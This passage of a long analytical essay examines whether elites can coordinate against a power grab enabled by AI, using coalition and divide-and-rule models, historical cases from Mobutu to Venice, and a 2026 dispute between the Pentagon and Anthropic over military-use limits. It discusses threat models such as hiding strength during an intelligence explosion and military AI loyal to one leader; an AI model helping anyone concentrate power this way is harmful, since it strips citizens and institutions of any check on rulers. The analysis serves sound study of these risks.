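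If four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to take control.

| Who takes control | Combined power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and any one other | 13 to 15 | 10 has more than half and expels the partner |
| 10 and any two others | 17 to 19 | 10 still has more than half and expels both |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | The three hold together |

Anyone who helps the strongest player is therefore helping to bring about their own expulsion. The three weaker players can expel the strongest, and they then stop, even though any two of them hold more than half of the remaining 12 units of power and could expel the third. Suppose Player 5 asks Player 4 to help expel Player 3. Player 4 refuses, because Player 5 would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 units and could expel Player 4 as well. Player 3 has the same reason to refuse a plot with either of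 the others. No player can take over alone, and any plot between two would endanger the weaker one, so all three stay, even if they don't like or trust one another.

This protection depends on the balance of power. If the strongest player grows from 10 to just over 12, he has more than half the total and rules alone. A player with 10 who understands the game therefore has a strong reason to hide his strength until he has passed 12. If his power doubles every year while the others stand still, he needs about three months to get from 10 to 12. If it doubles every month, he needs about eight days. All three of the others have to act within that time, because any two of them have at most 9 together.

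Success can also be temporary. If the player with 5 grows past 7 after the strongest player is gone, he has more power than 3 and 4 combined and can expel them both. A coalition of AI companies that was safe for its members in January might be dangerous for some of them by June. The model also assumes that everybody knows everybody's power, but real companies and governments would have to estimate it. A player with 4 who believes she has 6 might agree to a plot that destroys her.

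### What may stop powerful people from acting

Most elites would lose from a power grab, and the 80,000 Hours profile argues that this shared interest might let them coordinate against one and leave anyone who breaks ranks much worse off. The coalition example supports this view, since even the would-be ruler's friends have reason to fear him. Svolik's count of dictators removed by insiders also supports it.

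In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discusses why such people might fail to defend themselves. One reason is that today's checks on power, which developed over centuries, work at the pace of human institutions, so a sudden power grab during an intelligence explosion could be over before they respond. In the example above, a legislature that takes eight days to arrange a hearing would be too late.

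Confusion can stop elites from acting even when they have more time. Hadshar expects it to be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals large companies and governments are making in private. Powerful people are used to some corruption and collusion, so they may not be able to tell it apart from a change after which they "might now lose power forever". If one company is far ahead, a suspicious general might have to rely on that company's AI to examine its products.

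Elites may also be distracted. Hadshar imagines a threat of war, mass unemployment or a dispute over rights for AI systems taking up most of their attention. These issues would be serious, so nobody would need to invent a distraction. She compares this with the danger that AI poses to humanity as a whole. Elites have as much reason as anyone to want safety from that danger, but they remain divided and many pay it little attention.

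Finally, the would-be ruler could buy rivals off. If AI brings enormous returns to capital, almost anyone who owns some could become far richer, and Hadshar worries that many would give up their political power in exchange. In the table for Weingast's game, this is the extra 1 that the ruler pays B. The coalition model suggests that B should refuse, because a ruler who no longer needs B can take the money back. But a businessman who has profited from many deals with the same people may expect to profit from this one too, and he may be right until it is too late to resist.

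Hadshar adds that elites do not always act as if they want to prevent concentration of power. Some AI companies hope to be first to build AI that matches humans at everything, and the United States seeks dominance in AI, though none of them can be sure of winning. Warnings about a power grab could also encourage one. 80,000 Hours points out in its profile that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. A public warning can therefore lead rivals to unite or to compete for power, depending on whether they expect the others to join a defence.

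A takeover's speed and secrecy hinder rivals most when a company leader plans to overpower the state. They matter less if a president openly demands military AI that obeys him personally. Hadshar thinks this could happen even without an intelligence explosion and with several competitive AI companies. Those companies could stop him if they all refused to supply the AI. But a company that refuses alone may lose the contract to a competitor, so the companies would face a prisoner's dilemma even if each disliked the president's plan.

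Hadshar does not think failure is certain. She expects that people would "fight tooth and nail" against the danger if it were easy to see and no other issue seemed more urgent. The quality of their information is therefore especially important, and AI might improve it.

### Could AI help the rivals?

AI tools could search company accounts, chip purchases, electricity use and software for signs of a plot much faster than human investigators. In the example of the dictator's allies, the odd transfers were a poor sign because they also happened in 15 per cent of innocent years. Suppose an AI system could rule out most innocent explanations and cut that figure to 3 per cent. The same sign would then raise the allies' suspicion to 83 per cent instead of 50. They would be willing to rebel even with a 60 per cent chance of success, which would give them longer to act before the dictator became too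 powerful to overthrow.

80,000 Hours includes tools for reasoning and coordination in its list of ways to reduce the danger. Hadshar expects AI to make it easier to find out the truth, but she also expects the strongest actors to have the best models and the most data. This puts rival elites at less of a disadvantage than the public, since a large company or government can run powerful AI of its own. But if five rivals each learn of a plot without knowing that the others have too, each may still be afraid to act alone. A shared monitoring body that reported to all of them at once would be more useful than five separate, secret ones.

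AI might also help rivals rely on one another. Suppose a cloud company, a bank and an army each give a jointly inspected AI system the power to use one of their sanctions against a plotter. The system can cut off his computing power, freeze his money and block his bases, but only when all three approve. Because the sanctions take effect together, no member has to act alone or risk being punished for moving first. The arrangement would be dangerous if one party secretly controlled the system, and useless if the plotter could persuade any member to withhold approval.

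In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar raises the stronger possibility that AI systems could enforce deals indefinitely, though she is not sure this will be technically possible. If it is, rivals could promise to defend one another and know that the promise would be kept. But a few powerful states or companies could also use such deals to divide the world's resources among themselves, a joint takeover that none of them could later undo.

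Binding promises could also help a single would-be ruler. In the coalition example, the weakest player refuses to join the strongest because he would expel her as soon as they had won. If an AI system could guarantee that he never would, she might join him in return for a better share than the other two would give her. Together they would have 13 of the 22 units of power, enough to expel the others.

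## How a ruler defeats divided elites one at a time

A ruler whose rivals could remove him by acting together does not have to win most of them over. It may be enough that each rival expects him to bribe whichever one the others ask for help. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), model this strategy to explain how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could rob nearly everyone and still stay in power for decades.

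### The bribe that nobody collects

In their model, a ruler taxes two groups of producers and falls only if both act against him. Each year one group can propose a challenge. Before the other group responds, the ruler can change the taxes to take everything from the proposers and offer the money to the other group. If it accepts, he survives. Both groups expect this, so neither proposes a challenge, and the ruler goes on taxing both without paying the bribe. Unlike the rulers in Cason and Mui's experiments, he does not have to share his gains with a favourite.

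The strategy works only if he could pay. In a simplified version, each group would earn *a* a year without the ruler and keeps *b* a year under him. A group that joins a challenge gets *a* every year from now on. A group that refuses gets *b* every year plus a single bribe *X*. If δ is again the value of next year's payoff compared with this year's, it refuses when

*X* ≥ (*a* − *b*) / (1 − δ).

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 5 and δ is 0.8. The bribe then has to be at least 25. The ruler collects 5 in tax from each group and can seize the 5 that the challengers have left, which gives him 15. Another 10 a year from oil would be just enough to cover the bribe. Without the oil, he would have to let each group keep 7.5 to be safe. He would also have to tax less if the groups were more patient, since a one-off payment matters less to people who care more about future income. In the full model, too,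 kleptocrats do better when they have foreign aid or natural resources to spend and when their opponents are short-sighted. Profits from companies run almost entirely by AI could fund a ruler's bribes in the same way as oil.

Two of the assumptions suggest ways to resist. One is that the ruler can tax anyone as much as he likes at short notice, which is why Acemoglu and his co-authors connect this kind of rule with weak institutions. A court that stopped him from confiscating the challengers' income would prevent him from punishing them and deprive him of much of the money he uses to bribe the second group. The other is that he hears of the challengers' proposal before the second group has answered. If the groups could agree in secret and act the same day, his offer would come too late.

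Mobutu did sometimes have to reward opponents, and he could punish and reward the same man. In 1977 a court sentenced his former foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death for treason. Mobutu freed him a year later and made him prime minister in 1980. Nguza then fled abroad and denounced the regime, but by 1986 he was Mobutu's ambassador in Washington. Any politician thinking of joining Nguza in opposition had to consider that Nguza might soon return to the government.

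### Factions inside the group that takes power

A new dictator can use the same methods on the people who helped him. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz study this in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), with data on dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. They start with the group that seizes power, usually a party or a set of officers. Its members want a share in decisions that its leader wants to make alone. A disciplined group can threaten to replace him, but if the group is split into factions, he can bargain with each separately and drop those he no longer needs.

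A dictator's purges also create divisions, so Geddes and her co-authors measure how divided the group was by its traits before it took power. These include whether it already had an organised party and, if its members were soldiers, whether the leader was a senior officer or a junior one whom others had less reason to obey. They measure personal rule separately with eight indicators, including whether the dictator personally controls the security services, chooses the party's executive committee and promotes officers for loyalty.

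They find that leaders of divided groups go on to concentrate more power in their own hands, much of it in the first few years. The indicators of unity are indirect, and a country whose officers are divided probably has other weaknesses that help a strongman. Still, the finding fits the bargaining argument. Divisions among plotters may make a seizure of power less likely to succeed, but if it succeeds, one plotter is more likely to end up ruling the others instead of sharing power with them.

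Factions with their own soldiers are a partial exception. Their leaders can't always stop their men from attempting a coup, so the dictator can't safely rely on a bargain with them. Geddes and her co-authors argue that this is why many officers who take power create a new civilian party, whose members have no troops and owe the dictator their jobs. Dictators who created such parties faced fewer coups and lasted longer.

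### Russia's oligarchs, 1996 to 2003

The Russian bankers of the 1990s quickly went from kingmakers to subordinates. At the start of 1996 President Boris Yeltsin was deeply unpopular, and the Communist Gennady Zyuganov looked likely to win that summer's election. Several bankers had lent the government money in return for a claim on shares in its best oil and metals companies, and most could not take full ownership until after the vote. In *The Oligarchs* (2002), David Hoffman describes how some of the bankers, including Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, who had until then been bitter enemies, met in Davos that February and agreed to help Yeltsin win. They recruited Anatoly Chubais, the architect of privatisation, to help run the campaign, and supported it with their money and television channels. Yeltsin won in July.

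It was unusually easy for the bankers to act together in 1996. They faced one threat, a Communist victory in an election whose date they knew. The Communists had nothing to bribe them with, since no banker would have trusted a Communist president's promise that he could keep his oil company.

A year later, in July 1997, the threat was gone and the government auctioned a quarter of Svyazinvest, a telecommunications company. Gusinsky, backed by Berezovsky, had expected to get it, but Vladimir Potanin's group won with a bid of almost $1.9 billion. The losers used their newspapers and television channels to attack Chubais, who was by then in the government and had insisted on selling to the highest bidder. They publicised large payments that he and his colleagues had received for an unwritten book. Several of his allies lost their posts, Chubais lost the finance ministry, and Berezovsky had lost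 his own government job by November. The bankers could have accepted open auctions or divided the remaining companies among themselves, but nobody could make a loser keep to either arrangement, and each banker thought he had a good chance of winning the next fight.

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. In June police arrested Gusinsky, whose channel NTV had criticised the war in Chechnya. Seventeen leading businessmen signed a letter of protest. Gusinsky was out of jail within days, but in July he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas giant, in exchange for an end to the charges, and left Russia. That month Putin met 21 business leaders at the Kremlin. They came away understanding that they could keep what they had gained from privatisation if they stayed out of politics. Berezovsky went into exile later in the year.

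The letter suggests that a joint refusal was possible, at least for a few days. The businessmen still had newspapers, television and a large part of the country's export income. However, privatisation had been so irregular that prosecutors could have found a case against almost any of them, and the public loathed them. Oil had also risen from about $13 a barrel in 1998 to about $28, so the state needed their money less than it had under Yeltsin. Putin also offered quite generous terms to anyone who was not already a target.

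Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, did not keep to Putin's terms. He gave money to opposition parties, and in February 2003 he complained to Putin about official corruption in front of television cameras. Prosecutors arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev in July, and in October armed agents took Khodorkovsky off his plane in Siberia. The main business association expressed alarm and asked Putin for a meeting. Putin replied that there would be no bargaining over the case, and the association's members applauded him when he addressed their congress the next month. The state oil company Rosneft later acquired the largest part of Yukos.

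In 2003 the remaining oligarchs could have stopped investing, paid for a common defence or refused to do business with whoever took Yukos's assets. Any of these would have been expensive, and the state could have punished each oligarch who tried them separately. They could also tell themselves that Khodorkovsky had broken the rules, so his arrest did not threaten anyone who obeyed them. In Weingast's terms, the oligarchs had not agreed on a limit whose breach would lead them all to resist.

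Unity may well not have saved the oligarchs, since Putin controlled the police and the army and had the support of most voters. The one time they did act together, they helped get President Yeltsin re-elected in 1996, using means that included lopsided television coverage and a great deal of undeclared money. This gave them four more years, but it also preserved the powerful presidency that Putin used against them.

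### Companies that back the winner

Business leaders may also help a ruler because they expect him to reward his supporters. *Betting on Hitler* (2008), by Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth, examines companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange when Hitler came to power. It counts a company as connected if members of its management or supervisory board had given the Nazi party money or other substantial support. One in seven companies was connected, including many of the largest. Between January and March 1933, connected companies' shares rose 5 to 8 per cent more than other companies' shares, and differences between industries did not explain the gap.

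Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors evidently expected Nazi connections to be valuable. A company without them therefore had a reason to acquire some before its competitors did, even if its directors disliked Hitler. But the result does not show that business put him in power. A price rise after he became chancellor is weak evidence of who helped him get there, and one sympathetic director does not mean that the whole board wanted a dictatorship. Henry Ashby Turner's *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) argues that the party raised most of its money from its own members and that big business gave more to its rivals. Both findings could be true, because some companies could have backed Hitler early while business as a whole did not.

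The returns also don't show that the arrangement was good for companies in the long run. In 1937 Hermann Göring set up a state steel company that threatened the private producers of the Ruhr. Several of them planned a joint protest. After Göring warned them that he would regard it as sabotage, some refused to sign and the protest collapsed. Fritz Thyssen, one of Hitler's first major backers in industry, fled the country in 1939 and lost his property.

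The sociologist Mark Mizruchi gives a reason to think American business would do no better today. In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), he argues that after the Second World War the heads of large companies were fairly united and took some responsibility for the country. Strong unions and an active government gave them reason to compromise, and bankers, who sat on many boards, brought them together. In the 1970s they organised against unions and regulation, and largely won. With no opponent left, they stopped organising. Banks became less central, and the takeovers of the 1980s made chief executives focus on their own share price. On this account, companies are still very good at getting favours for themselves but much worse at acting together on anything larger.

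G. William Domhoff, another sociologist, disputed this in a 2015 exchange with Mizruchi. He thinks large companies still dominate policy through shared think tanks and lobbying groups, and that the moderation of the post-war years came more from union pressure than from executives' outlook. The large corporate tax cut of 2017 supports him, since it showed that companies could unite behind a policy that made nearly all of them richer. Uniting is harder when a president threatens one company and offers contracts to its competitors, because most companies would then lose money by standing together. Mizruchi's account seems to fit that situation better, and AI companies soon faced one like it.

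### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government tried to make Anthropic remove two limits on military use of its AI, one on autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance. This was not a power grab, and the government sought only what it called lawful uses. But someone trying to seize power would want both, so the dispute gives some idea of how AI companies might respond to a much worse demand.

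The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI had made surveillance possible on a scale the law was not written to address. Both bans were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

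Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense), met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department and its partners. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

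Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

#### The case for the government

Hegseth and Trump argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. The argument has merit because voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate the Pentagon, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If every supplier could choose which lawful operations its products supported, a few private firms would share control of the military. That concentration of power should also concern people worried about AI takeovers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also thought the company's process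 for granting exceptions was impractical in war. He said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right to choose what Anthropic sold, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That seems a fair answer to the charge that he wanted a veto, because the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. It does not fully answer the worry about accountability, because if every leading company set the same limits, the government would have no other supplier and private executives would have decided how the military could use AI. A president who controls the Pentagon's lawyers could also stretch an "all lawful uses" clause a long way. Congress could reduce the need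 for company limits by writing its own rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

#### What Anthropic's rivals did

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours after the government punished Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the deal included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, and asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". OpenAI had either obtained much of what Anthropic wanted, as Altman's account implies, or undercut Anthropic, as Amodei's does. Either way, the Pentagon had a replacement when Anthropic's refusal might otherwise have hurt it most.

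Employees behaved differently from their companies. Before the deadline, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging both employers to hold to Anthropic's two limits. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this tactic could work only while neither knew where the other stood. Their argument is close to the logic of the divide-and-rule model, though the signatories could not sign or refuse contracts for their companies.

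Anthropic also received help in court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, but neither company filed one in its own name. Retired officers, 149 former judges and four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. Google is a member of one of those associations, the CCIA. Only one outside brief supported the government.

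So Anthropic's rivals weakened it commercially, while their staff and trade associations supported it in court. Much of the reason is probably that supporting Anthropic in court was less risky than turning down a Pentagon contract. Contractors had good reason to help, because the government could do the same to them, and a brief filed through an association exposes no single company. A company that turns down a Pentagon contract loses the money and may become the next target. Customers had to weigh similar risks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fears about being associated with it.

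A joint refusal by the AI companies would have greatly weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position, but the Pentagon might still have prevailed. Hegseth had already raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, and he could have tried to compel the other companies too. Companies that unite against a government can deny it alternative suppliers, but they still need courts, legislators or the public to stop it from legally compelling them.

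Anthropic did have some leverage. In April it announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Within weeks the company was discussing collaboration with the White House, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying the model. The government was trying to exclude the company while using its best product. A weaker company would have had less to offer.

#### Two courts, two answers

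Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She cited as evidence an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also cited briefs from AI employees and trade associations on how the measures would frighten others into silence, so their support helped somewhat. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order permanently blocks the wider punishment but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

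The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, was far more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable and that the government did not trust the supplier. Those two formed the majority on 25 September, when the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a security risk.

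The September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them. Judge Lin's order still protects Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and military contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

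The outcome will affect whether the next company refuses a president's demand. If the September ruling stands, its executives will know that the government can exclude the company from military work while a competitor takes the contract, and that the courts may not object. If the full court overturns the ruling, a company that refuses will still lose the contract, but the government will find it harder to punish it further.

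## Pacts among elites

Anthropic's competitors had no agreement on what to do if the government punished one of them. Elites have sometimes agreed in advance how to share power and how to deal with anyone who takes more than their share. A few of these agreements lasted for generations. Some protected their members against a single ruler, but they also tended to exclude everyone else from power.

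### Three kinds of elite

*Elite Settlements* (Burton and Higley, 1987) describes a rare way for a country to escape repeated coups and civil wars. In an elite settlement, warring factions make a broad compromise and accept common limits on how they compete for power. Its four cases are England in 1688–89, which Weingast also studied, Sweden in 1809, Colombia in 1957–58 and Venezuela in 1958.

The idea is part of a wider theory in which the two sociologists sort national elites into three kinds. Disunited elites distrust one another and follow no common rules, so each faction fears that if it loses office, it will also lose its property or its members will be killed. A country with such elites may hold elections for a while, but sooner or later somebody seizes power by force. Elites united by agreed rules can disagree fiercely about policy, but they all have some access to decision-making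 and expect the loser of an election to survive and compete again. They produce stable representative government. Elites united by one ideology belong to a single party or movement and publicly profess its doctrine, as in the Soviet Union. Their regimes are stable but unrepresentative.

According to this theory, national elites are normally disunited, and economic development does not unite them. France is a leading example. Napoleon seized power in 1799, his nephew did the same in 1851, and an army revolt in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic as late as 1958. Much of Latin America had a similar record.

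This theory is hard to test without circular reasoning. If the main evidence that elites are united is that nobody has attempted a coup, their unity cannot explain why nobody has attempted one. Venezuela's elites, for example, counted as united in 1987, but officers attempted two coups in 1992, and the leader of the first, Hugo Chávez, won the presidency in 1998. A defender of the theory could reply that the elites had become disunited in the meantime, but would need evidence from before 1992 to show it. Written pacts help because a researcher can date them and see what follows. But a fair test would also have to include pacts that soon collapsed, because four settlements chosen for their success cannot show how often settlements fail.

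In this theory, elites united by agreed rules are still rivals with conflicting aims and separate resources. The rules give them a way to act together against someone who breaks them. A shared doctrine gives much less protection. In 1934 the Soviet Communist Party elected 139 full and candidate members to its Central Committee, and Stalin had 98 of them arrested and shot.

### Colombia shares out the state

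In Colombia, the Liberal and Conservative parties ended a civil war by agreeing to govern together whatever the voters decided. Their supporters had been fighting each other since the late 1940s in a conflict known as La Violencia, which killed perhaps 200,000 people. In June 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla overthrew the Conservative president, Laureano Gómez. Most Liberals and a rival faction of Conservatives welcomed the coup because they expected Rojas to stop the fighting and then hand power back to the parties. Instead he closed leading newspapers, started to build his own political movement and arranged to stay for another term.

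The parties now had a common enemy, but they had to negotiate with people they hated. In July 1956 the Liberal leader, Alberto Lleras Camargo, travelled to Benidorm, Spain, to see Gómez, who was in exile and whom many Liberals blamed for the killing. The two men agreed to work together to restore constitutional government. In May 1957 businesses, banks and students joined a national strike, and Rojas gave way to a junta of five officers who promised to hold elections. Lleras Camargo and Gómez met again in July, at Sitges, to work out how the parties would share power. Talking in private helped, because their followers might have called any concession a betrayal.

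The guarantees were unusually strong. Each party would get half the seats in Congress and half the posts in the cabinet, the courts and the civil service, however badly it did at the polls. Most laws needed a two-thirds majority, so neither party could legislate alone. About 95 per cent of voters approved these terms in a referendum in December 1957. The parties later agreed to take turns in the presidency and extended the arrangement, known as the National Front, from twelve years to sixteen. The pact nearly failed before it began, because a Conservative was supposed to have the first turn and Gómez would not accept the candidate of the rival Conservative faction. The parties settled on Lleras Camargo, a Liberal, and a Conservative followed him in 1962.

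Only Liberals and Conservatives could legally hold office, so communists could not stand under their own name and dissidents had to run under one of the two party labels. Pinzón Sánchez, in *El Estado plebiscitario creado por el pacto de Sitges 1.957*, a hostile account from the left, calls Sitges a pact at the heights of power and attributes to it the creation of a state organised to fight insurgents. Two guerrilla armies, the FARC and the ELN, formed in 1964. Political exclusion was one of the rebels' grievances, but other causes, such as disputes over land, were older than the pact. In 1970 Rojas ran for president on a Conservative ticket and lost by less than two percentage points in a count that his supporters considered fraudulent. Some of them helped found another guerrilla group, the M-19, named after the date of the election, 19 April.

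The pact also weakened from within. Because elections could not change the balance between the parties, politicians competed with members of their own party for jobs and favours. The parties competed freely for the presidency again from 1974 but kept sharing the cabinet until 1986. By then the government was trying to bring excluded groups back into politics. *Negotiated Settlement to Armed Conflict* describes how the government offered amnesty in the 1980s, negotiated with the guerrillas and set new ground rules for democratic opposition.

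*Elite settlements and democratic consolidation* (Peeler, Higley and Gunther, 2012) nevertheless places Colombia among the three most stable democracies in Latin America in recent decades. No general or party leader made himself dictator after 1958, and the war between the two parties ended. The pact worked very well for the party leaders, who had faced both dangers, but it did much less for peasants in areas where the army fought the guerrillas.

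### Who holds the weapons

Party leaders need votes and offices, but the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that oligarchs, people whose power comes from great wealth, care above all about keeping that wealth. In *Ruling Oligarchies*, a chapter of his book *Oligarchy* (2011), he writes that attacks on it can come from the poor, a ruler, or other oligarchs. How oligarchs respond depends on whether they have weapons of their own and whether they act separately or together.

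| Type of oligarchy | Who holds the means of force | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch | Each oligarch, in his own territory |
| Ruling | The oligarchs, who may hire fighters and partly disarm | The oligarchs together |
| Sultanistic | One ruler | That ruler |
| Civil | An impersonal state | Officials who do not govern as oligarchs or for them |

The Public Source, a Beirut magazine, cites Indonesia under Suharto and the Philippines under Marcos as cases where one man controlled the means of force and settled disputes among unarmed oligarchs. It places Lebanon closest to a ruling oligarchy and classes the United States and Singapore as civil oligarchies, where the rich rely on institutions for protection. *Civil Oligarchies* (Winters, 2012) makes complete disarmament part of the definition of this type. Billionaires in a civil oligarchy need no army as long as courts and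 police protect their property, so American oligarchs spend their money on lawyers and tax experts.

A takeover by one person would turn a civil oligarchy into a sultanistic one, and a joint takeover would turn it into a ruling one. AI could cause either change. A president whose military AI obeys only him would have the power Suharto had, but wouldn't need generals to keep it. Billionaires who can buy their own drone forces would no longer have to stay disarmed.

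The theory predicts that the rich will cooperate most reliably to defend their wealth. That fits American companies' support for the 2017 tax cut, but not the Russian oligarchs' failure to defend Khodorkovsky. Defending wealth therefore seems a weaker basis for a pact when a ruler can choose his victims. The rich may also defend their wealth by submitting to the ruler, as Putin's oligarchs did.

### Venice limits its doge and closes its council

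Venice had the most durable ruling oligarchy in Europe. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014) traces how Venetian merchants took power from the doge, the city's elected head, and then kept it from everyone else.

Between 810 and 1032, every doge of Venice was related to another doge, and most came from one of three dynasties. Trade with the eastern Mediterranean made many other families rich, but they could challenge a doge only by acting together. A revolt exiled Doge Otto Orseolo, who nearly returned before the silk merchant Domenico Flabanico took office in 1032. From then on, a doge could not appoint his successor and had to abide by the decisions of two judges.

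In 1171 the Byzantine emperor seized thousands of Venetians living in his empire. Doge Vitale Michiel II sent a fleet to free them, but it failed, and a mob killed him in May 1172. The next change came when the leading merchants created an elected Great Council. Each new doge swore a public oath listing what he must not do, such as judge cases against himself, and the council added to the list whenever it chose a successor. The doge also had to consult six councillors who answered to the Great Council. The public list gave Venetian nobles the kind of shared limit that Weingast recommends.

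The rules for choosing a doge also made plotting difficult. Under the system of 1268, officials drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot, then cut them by lot to 9. Those 9 named 40 men, who were cut by lot to 12. The 12 named 25, who were cut the same way to 9. Those 9 named 45, who were cut to 11, and the 11 named the 41 electors. A family that wanted to buy the office could not know whom to bribe until very late. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) argues that such limits lasted because Venetian nobles had incentives to watch and restrain one another. The economist Mancur Olson, quoted in Econlib's *A Humble State with No Motorcade*, similarly notes that the leading families of some Italian cities took pains to keep their chief executive from becoming an autocrat. He cites Venice and also Genoa, whichoffered the example of the podestà, an outsider.

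Success in trade then threatened the families already in power. To measure this threat, Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from surviving lists of the Great Council's members between 1261 and 1296. At the start, 21 families held half the seats. By the end, 47 of the original 162 families had lost all their seats, and 50 new families, many of them long-distance traders, held 13 per cent of seats. Some of the greatest families also lost ground, including the Falier, who had already supplied two doges and fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

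The established families responded with a series of laws known as the Serrata, or closure. After four failed attempts, a motion passed on 28 February 1297 that re-elected anyone who had sat in the council in the past four years, provided that 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council approved. Outsiders had to meet much stricter requirements. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could sit. About 1.2 per cent of families dropped out each year before the closure, and the rate afterwards was roughly a ninth of that.

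Commoners then lost much of their access to trade. Many poor Venetians had entered trade through the colleganza, a contract in which an investor supplied the goods and a travelling merchant usually kept a quarter of the profit. Of the contracts that survive from 1241 to 1261, 51 per cent involved a commoner, meaning a merchant whose family did not sit in the council during the period that Puga and Trefler examined. The share fell to 27 per cent in 1310–23. In 1324 the city limited what a merchant could ship to the value of his assessed wealth, and only one of the 34 surviving contracts from then until 1342 involved a commoner. The state also began to auction voyages on its galleys, which carried the most valuable goods, and let only nobles bid. Surviving contracts are an imperfect sample, but the share also fell in the papers of a single notary who worked before and after 1324, so the drop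 is probably not due to a change in which notaries' records survived.

The nobles kept power through force and concessions. They put down an attempted coup by commoners in 1300 and an armed revolt in 1310, then set up the Council of Ten, which came to run a secret police. Historians dispute the reasons for the 1310 revolt, whose leaders included men from the old Querini and Tiepolo families and may have acted from private grudges. The nobles also let into the Great Council rich families who could have led further revolts. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure, and the membership had more than doubled, to about 950. Some historians therefore regard the reform mainly as an enlargement, but the trade contracts support the view that the larger council became a closed group.

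No doge ever made himself sole ruler. Marino Falier tried in 1355, with help from commoners, and the Council of Ten had him beheaded within days of discovering the plot. The republic survived until Napoleon's invasion in 1797. Power did narrow within the nobility, and by 1495–1529, 12 families closely linked by marriage accounted for half of all investment in the galleys. Venice comes close to a real case of the invented example of Ada and Boris, in which partnership made a joint takeover more likely and a personal one less likely. A modern equivalent might be a licence to train advanced AI that existing developers receive automatically and newcomers can get only with those developers' consent. Such a licence could include excellent rules against domination by any one developer and still leave the public with no say.

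### Rome's nobles lose control of their generals

The nobles of the Roman Republic also had rules against one-man rule. Two consuls shared the highest office for one year, each could block the other, and the law limited how soon a man could hold it again. These rules restrained ambitious men for centuries. But by the first century BC, conquest had made military commands enormously profitable, and a successful general could return with a fortune and an army that trusted him more than it trusted the Senate.

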